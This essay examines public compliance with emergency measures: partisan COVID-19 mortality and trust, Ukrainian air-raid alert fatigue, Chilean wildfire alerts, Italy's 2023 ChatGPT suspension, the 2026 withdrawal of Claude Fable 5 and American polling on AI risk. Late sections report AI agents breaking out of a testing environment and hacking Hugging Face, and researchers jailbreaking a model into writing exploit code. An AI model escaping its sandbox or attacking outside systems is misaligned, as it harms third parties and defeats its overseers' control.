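| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021, after all adults became eligible for vaccination | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

In the second period, about 126 Republicans and 118 Democrats died for every 100 deaths that would normally have occurred in each group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in the first period could easily be.

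The timing points to vaccines, and the gap was widest in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But Wallace and colleagues did not know whether any individual had been vaccinated, and they could not adjust for illness, race, income or health insurance. Those differences existed before April 2021, so they could explain the gap only if they became more deadly at that time, perhaps because of the Delta variant. Most of the gap came from Ohio, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had higher excess mortality. Florida records the party people choose when they register, while in Ohio the researchers counted only people who had recently voted in a party's primary. The Ohio sample may therefore contain more committed partisans, which could explain some of the difference between the states.

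The first row of the table suggests that the distancing gap of 2020 did not kill many more Republicans than Democrats. Gollwitzer and colleagues found some support for a link between weaker distancing and faster growth in infections and deaths, but they compared counties, not individuals. A likely reason for the lack of a large party gap in deaths is that distancing protects everyone nearby, so a careless person can infect a careful neighbour of the other party, whereas a vaccine mostly protects the person who has it.

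*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026) uses a long-running study of Americans who were in school in the mid-1990s. It finds that the link between politics and mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

### Trust by 2026

The partisan gap in confidence in scientists grew first because Democrats' confidence rose, and later because Republicans' fell. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* reports that in April 2020 Democrats' confidence in medical scientists rose while Republicans' stayed flat. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in autumn 2023. It had recovered slightly, to 66%, by October 2024, when the figure for Democrats was 88%.

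Trust in health agencies can change with their leadership. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became Trump's health secretary in February 2025, Democrats' trust in the CDC fell in KFF's polls, which narrowed the gap between the parties. Democrats might therefore be the ones to doubt a future CDC warning, as Republicans were in 2021.

It is hard to know how many Americans would accept such restrictions again. In an early 2025 Pew survey, nearly four in ten people, including most Republicans, said there should have been fewer restrictions on public activity. Somewhat more said the restrictions had been about right. But respondents were judging a danger that had passed, and people who resented closed restaurants in 2020 might still accept them for a deadlier disease.

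### Limits on governors' powers

Opposition to the measures led to some changes in the law. In Michigan, protesters blocked the streets around the state capitol in April 2020, and two days later Trump posted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" on Twitter. The Republican legislature later refused to extend the state of emergency, but the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, kept it in force under a 1945 law. In October the state's supreme court ruled that this law gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. Within days, the state health department reissued many of the rules under a separate public health law. Opponents also collected enough signatures to put a repeal of the 1945 law before the legislature, which passed it in July 2021. Whitmer could not veto the repeal because it had been proposed by petition.

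In May 2021, slightly more than half of Pennsylvania voters approved two constitutional amendments limiting the governor's emergency powers. Before then, Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat facing a Republican legislature, could declare a disaster for 90 days, renew it, and veto any attempt by legislators to end it. A declaration now expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority in both chambers can end one without the governor's consent. Legislators used the new power within weeks to end the COVID-19 declaration.

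Republican opposition to Democratic governors does not fully explain these limits, because some legislatures restricted governors of their own party. Ohio's Republican legislature overrode Republican Governor Mike DeWine's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. New York's Democratic legislature withdrew the special powers it had given Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat, who was by then facing scandals over nursing-home deaths and sexual harassment. Legislators of either party may dislike being left out of decisions for a year. In the states that changed their laws, a governor who wants to extend an emergency measure may now have to persuade legislators as well as the public, sometimes within three weeks.

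## Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Americans disagreed about how dangerous COVID-19 was, so it was hard to tell whether people who ignored the rules were tired of them or had never believed in them. Ukraine's air-raid alerts make it easier to separate fatigue from disbelief, because hardly anyone there doubts that Russia fires missiles and drones at cities. But an alert may cover a whole city or region, and most end without a strike near the person who heard the siren. By February 2026, children in Ukraine had spent an average of about 4,000 hours under alert, according to a Save the Children analysis carried by Newswav (2026).

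Polls from 2023 found broad acceptance of the alerts but little use of shelters. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинцы разделились по вопросу объявления тревог во время взлетов российского МиГ-31* reports a November survey on the alerts issued whenever a Russian jet that can carry Kinzhal missiles takes off. These alerts had lengthened from about half an hour to three hours or more, yet 51% of Ukrainians wanted one every time and no more than 5% opposed them altogether. In Kyiv, 57% thought the risk of a missile strike on their city was high, but 59% wanted alerts only when the situation justified them. Kot's *Сколько украинцев идут в бомбоубежище во время воздушной тревоги*, published that August, reports a poll in which 42.9% said they did nothing during an alert, up from 36.7% in January. Only 6.9% went to a bomb shelter, and 45.7% said they had no way to reach one.

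Low shelter use does not always mean that people feel safe. Suspilne's *В Україні ходять в укриття під час тривоги?* reports that 85% of 16,800 people interviewed in 21 cities in spring 2024 had not been in a shelter in the previous four weeks. Only 6% had been in one in Uzhhorod, a city in the far west that Russia seldom attacks, and in Kharkiv, which is heavily bombed and close to the Russian border. A missile can reach Kharkiv so quickly that many people probably see little point in setting off for a shelter.

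### What 17 million phones recorded

In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used phone location records, rather than a survey, to measure how people responded to air-raid alerts. They studied 3,256 alerts from mid-March to the end of September 2022, with data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country. Ukrainians got the alerts through an app, Telegram channels and sirens. All three gave the same basic information, so the researchers treated them as one warning.

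The researchers counted movement as the response to an alert. They measured how far each phone moved between the position reports it sent at intervals through various apps. For each alert, they estimated average movement in every minute from ten minutes before the warning to thirty minutes after it, then combined the results.

The timing of the alerts made it possible to estimate their effect on movement. Civilians cannot predict the minute at which the military will detect a missile, so their movement just before an alert is a fair comparison for their movement just after it. Movement was flat in the ten minutes before an alert and jumped immediately afterwards. Some people may have been reacting to explosions, but few other causes could have coincided with so many alerts.

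The response to alerts was strongest from March to June and much weaker from July to September. Ulianovska (2023), in *'Alert Fatigue' Is Costing Ukrainians Their Lives*, dates the decline to three or four months into the war. The decline was smaller in rural areas.

### Weariness or adaptation

Finding shelter closer by does not fully explain why Ukrainians moved less. Phones also record altitude, and in the first months they moved downwards after an alert, as they would if people were going to basements, but this effect later almost disappeared.

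They could also have followed the "rule of two walls", sheltering indoors with at least two walls between themselves and the street. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested this by looking at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, and phones that kept moving. Both groups showed much the same decline. This is the weakest of their tests, because someone away from home may be in an office with a safe corridor, and most people who keep moving during an alert have not taken cover. The government had publicised the rule by 16 March, so ignorance of it cannot explain why people ran in the spring, but they may have come to prefer a corridor after a few nights in a cellar. In Kot's poll a year later, 26.1% looked for a place between two walls and 18.6% sat away from the windows, and location data would hardly register either response.

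To test whether people had learned to ignore unreliable alerts, the researchers grouped alerts by how often recent ones in the same area had been false alarms. The response fell about as much where recent alerts had been accurate as where they had often been false. This counts against the simplest version of the argument about false alarms in the American terrorism alerts. But an alert can be accurate for a region and still give a particular resident little information about her own danger. For example, she could hear forty accurate alerts without an explosion near her if every strike hit the far side of her province.

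The average response could also have fallen because the most frightened people had left, even if those who stayed responded as before. The number of phones in the data changed in line with United Nations figures on displacement. Phones travelled similar distances per day throughout, apart from a temporary rise in August, so people had not become less mobile in general. Neither the phone counts nor the distances show that the same individuals responded less in August than in March.

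To test for fatigue directly, the researchers compared people who had spent more and less time under alert in the previous 21 days. In March and April the two groups responded alike. Later, those with more exposure responded less, although the researchers call the extra decline marginal. Learning would produce the same pattern, since the people who had spent longest under alert also had the most experience for judging the odds.

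Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore have very good evidence of alert fatigue, but less evidence that weariness caused it. They also found that people 275 km farther from the front line responded about half as much, which suggests that people were weighing the risk. But by the last period, people near the front were responding less too, even though they had the most reason to keep taking cover.

### The casualty estimate

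Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that if nobody had moved after the alerts, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, or 45% of the number recorded. Assuming that people would have taken cover without alerts as often as they did in the last period, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%. These percentages imply about 3,600 recorded casualties, so the alerts prevented an estimated 26% to 31% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. The researchers also estimate that Ukrainians could have avoided 8% to 15% of the casualties if they had kept responding as they did at first.

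To get these figures, the researchers used data from the early months of the war to measure how casualties during an alert varied with people's movement after it began. They then calculated how many more or fewer casualties there would have been if people had moved more or less, allowing for changes in the number and deadliness of attacks.

The result assumes that moving to shelter itself prevented the casualties, but towns where people moved quickly may also have had better shelters or lighter attacks. It also assumes that the relationship between movement and casualties in the spring still held in the summer. If many people had switched to sheltering in corridors by then, the calculation counts them as unprotected and overstates the casualties caused by fatigue.

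### When ignoring a siren makes sense

On 16 November 2026 Kyiv had 14 alerts lasting 5 hours and 25 minutes in total, according to alerts.in.ua's *SITREP — UKRAINE AIR RAID WARNING STATUS* (2026). They averaged 23 minutes, and the site logged one report of an explosion in the city.

Suppose a woman in Kyiv can expect to live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, and each alert brings one death on average in a city of three million. If everyone is equally at risk and a shelter gives complete protection, going to the shelter adds about 7 minutes to her life expectancy, but she loses 23 minutes making the trip. Staying upstairs is a reasonable choice, even though one death per alert is a pessimistic assumption that would mean 14 deaths in Kyiv on a day with 14 alerts. If taking her laptop into the corridor halves her risk, she gains 3.5 minutes of life expectancy and loses perhaps one minute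 moving there.

Her decision changes if drones and missiles have different sirens. Suppose that out of every ten alerts, nine are for drones, which kill one person in total, and one is for missiles, which kill nine. The average is still one death per alert, so with a single kind of siren she would ignore all ten. If she can tell them apart, going to the shelter is worth 63 minutes of her time during the missile alert and less than one minute during a drone alert. If everybody reasoned like this, they would go to the shelter once in ten alerts and avoid nine deaths out of ten.

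The risk is not equal, and someone who lives beside a power station should go to a shelter more often. People can also be slow to notice that the risk has changed. Someone who has slept through two hundred alerts may sleep through the first one after Russia starts using a more dangerous weapon. Fear can also return for reasons that have little to do with the risk. *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (Kovalenko, 2026) describes a six-year-old who began to panic at sirens after a blast hit her family's apartment.

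### New warnings in Ukraine and Israel

In September 2026 the Ukrainian government split air-raid alerts into two levels, a distinction much like the one in the example. Jet-powered drones had been setting off about a dozen alerts a day in Kyiv, which stopped metro trains from crossing the river and badly hurt businesses. AFP's *Ukraine introduces two-tier air alert over intense Russian strikes* (2026) reports that President Zelensky announced a yellow level, generally for drones, and a red level for missiles and large-scale attacks. According to Censor.NET's *New alert levels to be introduced in Ukraine to indicate threat*, sirens stopped sounding the all-clear, and officials were to limit alerts to smaller areas and review weekly which threats belonged to each level.

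During a yellow alert, people can carry on as normal, and businesses can stay open if they meet safety rules. According to Mediafax's *Ucraina introduce un sistem de alertă antiaeriană pe două niveluri*, the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, argued that the economy had to keep running so that people received their wages and the state its taxes. A red alert requires people to go to a shelter at once, but people can still be in danger during a yellow alert. On the day of Zelensky's announcement, a drone hit a university building in Kyiv during classes, while 160 students were in its shelter.

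Soon afterwards, a survey asked users of a job website what they did when an alert came during work. Minfin's *Каждый четвертый украинец продолжает работать даже во время красного уровня угрозы* (2026) and a Delo.ua article with the same headline report the answers.

| Response during work | Yellow alert | Red alert |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to a shelter | 7% | 20% |
| Move to a safer place in the building | 17% | 20% |
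| Keep working | 35% | 26% |
| Depends on the situation | 29% | 25% |

Nearly three times as many people said they went straight to a shelter during a red alert as during a yellow one, which means many people were still paying attention after more than four years of sirens. A quarter kept working through a red alert. When asked why they did not go to a shelter, 38% said they saw no need to go every time, 37% said the shelter was too far away or hard to reach, and 13% said their employer expected them to keep working. Another question found that 17% regularly worked when they wanted to take cover. As with self-isolation during the pandemic, some of what looks like fatigue is a lack of practical means to comply. There was no equivalent survey before the change, so this one cannot show whether the new levels increased sheltering overall.

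During the war with Iran in 2026, Israel's Home Front Command tried to give people more time by sending a general warning 10 to 20 minutes before an expected missile, followed by a siren about 90 seconds before. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Command credited this procedure, along with people staying near shelters, with keeping casualties low, though this was an early judgement by the organisation that ran the warnings. Later in March, an unnamed security source told Ynet that the biggest fear was "indifference on the home front" from one siren to the next.

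The Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *Public Preferences and Protective Measures during Operation "Roaring Lion"* describes a survey of 1,000 Israelis at the end of that month. Their reasons for not going to shelters included fatigue and a low perceived chance of a hit, but also crowding, too little time to get there and fear of falling on the way. The institute's *Protective Space Preferences and Measures Among People With Disabilities* reports that people with disabilities sheltered less consistently and were more likely to be hurt on the way. A single survey cannot show whether Israelis had become less responsive since the first sirens.

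### What an evacuation message should contain

*How to best evacuate civilians during war* (University of St. Gallen, 2025) describes a July 2022 experiment in which economists showed 2,006 Ukrainians different versions of an evacuation message. Some versions stressed different consequences of staying, such as death or worse living conditions, while others included a plan with transport, routes and instructions. Which consequence a message stressed made no significant difference, but including a plan raised the message's rated effectiveness by about 5%.

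Pompeo (2025), one of the economists, calls this 5% improvement dramatic in *Saving Lives During War*, which overstates it. The experiment measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether they left. In the same survey, people who had received an offer of transport or information on how to leave were more likely to have evacuated, but people who already planned to go may have been the ones who asked for transport.

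Two of the researchers presented the results to officials in the Donetsk region, where many residents were refusing to leave. Evacuation workers were then advised to tell people exactly where they would live and how much money they would get. Officials said this persuaded several families with children who had refused to leave. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, because there was no comparison group.

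Van Dijcke and colleagues, by contrast, recommend making people more aware of the risk. Around Victory Day, Independence Day and other commemorations in 2022, the government announced that it had credible intelligence of Russian attacks. People then responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to similar alerts at other times (elsewhere in the paper, the figure is nearly twice as strongly). The two findings can both be right, because people in a war zone already know they might die and learn nothing from being told so, but they did learn from the holiday warnings that the danger was greater than usual that day.

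### Repeated alerts in the Chilean wildfires

Wildfires in Chile's Valparaíso region killed 137 people in February 2024. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, studied the evacuation using data from about 580,000 phones on one network. They counted how many phones connected to each mast every 15 minutes and compared the counts with those from the week before.

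The authorities sent the first evacuation message at 16:45 on 2 February. Average connections per mast fell 80% within an hour and a half, from a peak of 658 to 132. The peak was about 50% above normal, perhaps because people were calling each other about the fire, so the fall from the normal level was nearer 70%. Connections also fell steeply in places that had received no warning, especially richer ones. Elejalde and colleagues infer that poorer residents relied more on official messages, while richer ones left regardless. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the message from that of news reports or the sight of the fire. Some of the drop may also have come from masts losing power rather than people evacuating.

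The first message on the second day, at 10:45, had no visible effect on connections. Phone activity was 20% to 40% above normal, so the area had not emptied. Elejalde and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as a possible reason for the lack of response. However, the response was also weak in communities that received their first warning that day. Residents there may have judged from the news or the smoke that the fire threatened them less than it had threatened others the day before.

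## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 by giving an order to one American company, OpenAI, which then cut off access for everyone in Italy. Unlike an evacuation message, the order did not depend on the public acting on it.

The authority was worried about privacy and children, not a catastrophe. The case therefore shows how people respond to losing an AI service, but it is poor evidence of how they would respond if a government told them the service endangered everybody.

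### The order and its conditions

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released four months earlier, leaked some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Pasquale Stanzione, president of Italy's data protection authority, acted alone under an emergency procedure and temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of users in Italy. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member board confirmed it within a month, which the board did on 8 April.

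The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its algorithms. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists two more grounds: some of ChatGPT's output about people was false, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

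The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access itself.

OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and soon asked it to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. Among other things, it had to explain on its website how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to ask users in Italy their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

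OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after withdrawing it. ANSA (2023) quotes the authority's statement acknowledging the changes, and OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had met the demands. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, had set out the specific conditions for ending the emergency measure. American officials never announced such conditions for ending their colour-coded terrorism alerts.

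In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio argue that the authority could have avoided the ban by talking to OpenAI first. They also criticize the order for not explaining how the authority had weighed people's freedom to use ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to the conditions within weeks, which supports their first point, but it may have agreed so quickly because it had already lost its Italian users.

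### Whether programmers produced less

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study, appeared to show that the suspension reduced the output of Italian programmers. Its summary reports that output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The study used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in activity among users in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days, to exclude the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally.

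The 50% figure applied only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on an average day, and the suspension appeared to lower this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly. None of the four measures changed significantly among users who listed no organisation.

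Only one of these eight results was statistically significant. If the suspension had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. Kreitmeir and Raschky had named releases as their preferred measure, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely, but a fall in releases does not show that output as a whole fell.

In March 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which added Spain to the comparison, covered more than 36,000 users and separated them by experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days after the suspension, but the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although over a slightly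 longer period they became less likely to close issues (reported bugs and other tasks). Across all users, the chance of producing anything rose by about 5%.

The later study supersedes the first, which should no longer be cited as evidence that the suspension halved output. The later study's nine main measures do not include releases as a separate measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people who saw the wrong answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. An experienced programmer would catch more of these mistakes. Their explanation is plausible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the GitHub records do not show who was using it. If only a third of the less experienced programmers were using it, losing it must have made that third about 30% more likely to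 produce something, which seems a lot. The result is also a poor guide to what programmers would lose today, because in 2023 they had had only four months to become dependent on ChatGPT.

Some Italians evaded the block. The first version of the study found a significant increase in the use of tools for reaching blocked sites, while the second calls its evidence tentative. Pollicino and De Gregorio mention reports that downloads of such tools rose by 400%. This evidence doesn't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, and a 400% rise could still mean few downloads if there were very few before the block.

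### What people posted on X

Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, studied 15,005 Italian posts on X (formerly Twitter) from a week before the suspension to a week after it. Each post mentioned ChatGPT and at least one of ten other terms, such as "privacy" or the Italian for "block".

A computer program rated the tone of each post. It classed 34% as negative before the suspension, 61% during it and 36% afterwards. However, it did not rate opinions of the suspension itself. An angry post accusing OpenAI of stealing data would count as negative even if the writer supported the suspension.

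To gauge people's opinions more closely, the researchers removed retweets and other duplicates, then read a random sample of 750 posts. Only 152 made an argument about the suspension, with 100 against it and 52 in favour. Most of the rest reported the news or discussed AI in general.

| Position | Argument | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Against | The suspension is authoritarian or violates personal freedom | 25 |
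| Against | It holds Italy back technologically | 22 |
| Against | It is pointless, because other companies already have everyone's data | 22 |
| Against | Public institutions do not deserve trust | 16 |
| Against | It harms businesses and innovation | 12 |
| Against | ChatGPT was already obeying the law | 3 |
| In favour | It protects personal data | 28 |
| In favour | Companies must respect the law and people's rights | 19 |
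| In favour | It is compatible with innovation | 5 |

Some people who distrusted institutions brought up the pass that Italy had required during COVID-19. They were irritated that the state was now defending their privacy after restricting it during the pandemic. Resentment of one emergency measure can evidently make people more suspicious of the next, even when a different body orders it for a different reason.

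Bolici and colleagues conclude that banning technologies like ChatGPT is likely to be unpopular and ineffective. Their data cannot support this, because people who post are a poor sample of the public. Daily users of ChatGPT have a reason to complain when they lose it, but people who have never used it will rarely post that they approve of the ban.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. A hundred use ChatGPT, and 70 of them oppose the suspension. Of the 900 who do not use it, 300 oppose the suspension and 600 support it. If one in ten users and one in 300 non-users post about the suspension, whatever their view, there will be 13 posts, 8 of them against. Someone who judged opinion by the posts would think that 62% of the town opposed the suspension, when 37% did.

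### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three years later the United States government caused a much larger withdrawal, citing national security. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from every customer worldwide.

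The order was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Steptoe notes that reporters traced it to the Commerce Department and a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against malicious use.

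Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no specifics. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter, which it claims blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

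On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

There is little evidence on how users reacted. A petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, asked the government to withdraw the order and repeated Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was minor. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* draws largely on Reddit posts to describe customers trying to get refunds. Steptoe advised professional users not to rely on a single AI model for anything critical.

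Complaints continued after Fable 5 came back. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes users who were annoyed by the price, the usage limits and the new filter, which blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic then planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from 8 July. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that it postponed this after a backlash online. Users complained about losing access for both commercial and security reasons, so their complaints about the government's order are weak evidence that they had considered the danger and dismissed it.

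Responses to a survey during the suspension differed greatly from the posts. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,690 American adults thought the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But the question assumed that the risk was established, which Anthropic disputed. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and most chose neither.

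### Restricting use and restricting supply

A government can restrict the use of a product by telling the public not to use it, or restrict its supply by telling companies to stop providing it. Curfews and speed limits restrict use, so they work only to the extent that millions of people comply. Both AI suspensions restricted supply. If a government asked a chatbot's ten million users to stop using it and 95% complied, half a million would still be using it. If the company switches the chatbot off, users' opinion of the order makes no immediate difference.

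Restricting supply is also fast. The programmer Simon Willison logged Fable 5's replies to a greeting that his computer sent about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm Washington time (Willison, 2026), less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. American gasoline rationing in the Second World War also restricted supply, but it needed thousands of local boards.

Acting this quickly makes the measures less precise. The American order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to Fable 5. Italian adults lost access to ChatGPT partly because OpenAI had not been checking whether users were children.

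A supply order also reaches only suppliers the government can punish. If a rival abroad offers a similar model, or people have already downloaded one to run on their own computers, switching off one company's service may achieve little. And the companies have to comply. Bove cites a report in Politico that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but the company obeyed within hours once it received a legal order. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the government could have put at risk, and a company with less to lose might have gone to court.

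Consent still affects how long such an order can last. The American price ceilings on meat in 1946 applied to sellers, not shoppers, but President Truman had to drop them within weeks. Neither AI suspension strained the public as much. Italians could use other chatbots during the four weeks without ChatGPT, and Anthropic's customers kept its older models. Later in 2026, American politicians debated shutdown powers that could remove the substitutes as well, and many more people would then notice the loss.

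## American opinion on AI danger in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Americans heard, nearly all of them from the news, that AI systems had begun to escape control. The main event came in July, when OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

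News of other breaches followed, at companies, research institutions and government agencies. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model over safety concerns. Even heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

On 19 September, President Trump listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes he blames on Democrats, alongside Russia and his two impeachments. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) describes the post as referring to the campaign against AI, which Trump said had begun with an attack on data centres. A supporter who read the post could easily have concluded that the alarm as a whole was false, although Trump did not say that the Hugging Face break-in was invented.

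Most people had little knowledge with which to judge either account. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 45% of adults thought they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier.

### Slowing AI, stopping it and opposing data centres

Most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, but very few wanted to stop it completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. But most also thought the country needed AI to stay competitive.

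The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) reports that 27% thought the speed was about right, and that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

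People can say that AI is developing "too fast" and still oppose every limit on it. The phrase also leaves open what they are afraid of. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October asked Americans about particular dangers of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a high risk of each.

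| Possible result of AI's growth | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, perhaps because of the summer's news, but a single poll cannot show whether concern about it had risen. A third of the country is a large share to see a high risk of extinction, but far more people called AI's development too fast, so many of those who wanted a slower pace must have had other reasons. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reported that people who rated AI's risks as high, when explaining why in their own words, most often said that it would weaken human skills and relationships. Halting the training of a dangerous model would not have addressed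 that worry or the truck driver's.

In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and more opposed them in their own communities. Stan cites a New York Times/Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, published on 15 September, in which 61% opposed data centres for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports lower opposition to a local data centre among 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March, with 49% opposed and 21% in favour. About 30% took neither side, so the difference from the later polls may come partly from the choice of answers.

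Some objections to data centres, such as noise and the price of electricity, have nothing to do with what the AI inside might do. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres and only one-third saw a high risk of extinction, so at least a third must have opposed the centres without seeing that risk. Someone who campaigns to keep a data centre out of her county does not necessarily support an emergency limit on AI, although Trump treated the data-centre campaign and the warnings about AI as one movement.

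### Whether the July break-in changed opinion

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI in 2023. That year the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. AP-NORC asked adults how fast AI was moving, not what they wanted done about it, so its 64% does not show that this support had fallen. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% said AI could threaten civilisation. This is nearly twice the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in 2026, but "could threaten" is much easier to agree with than "high risk", and a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

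Measuring a change in opinion requires repeating a question in the same words, and Pew has the longest series, which asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, but not gradually. OODA Loop's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) gives Pew's figures as 38% in December 2022 and 52% the following summer. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the largest change in the series followed the release of a product that people could try for themselves, in a period without any AI disaster.

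Three pollsters asked about the pace of AI's advance in similar words in 2026. Pew Research Center asked in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov (2026) around the start of June, and AP-NORC in late September, about ten weeks after the break-in.

| Interviews | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
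|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% | 74% |
| 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

The headline share hardly moved, but among people who gave an opinion it appears to have dropped by about ten points, which is hard to believe after that summer's events. AP-NORC probably did not offer "not sure" as an answer, so many people without a firm view would have picked the middle option. The three polls cannot show whether opinion rose or fell slightly, but they make a large jump unlikely.

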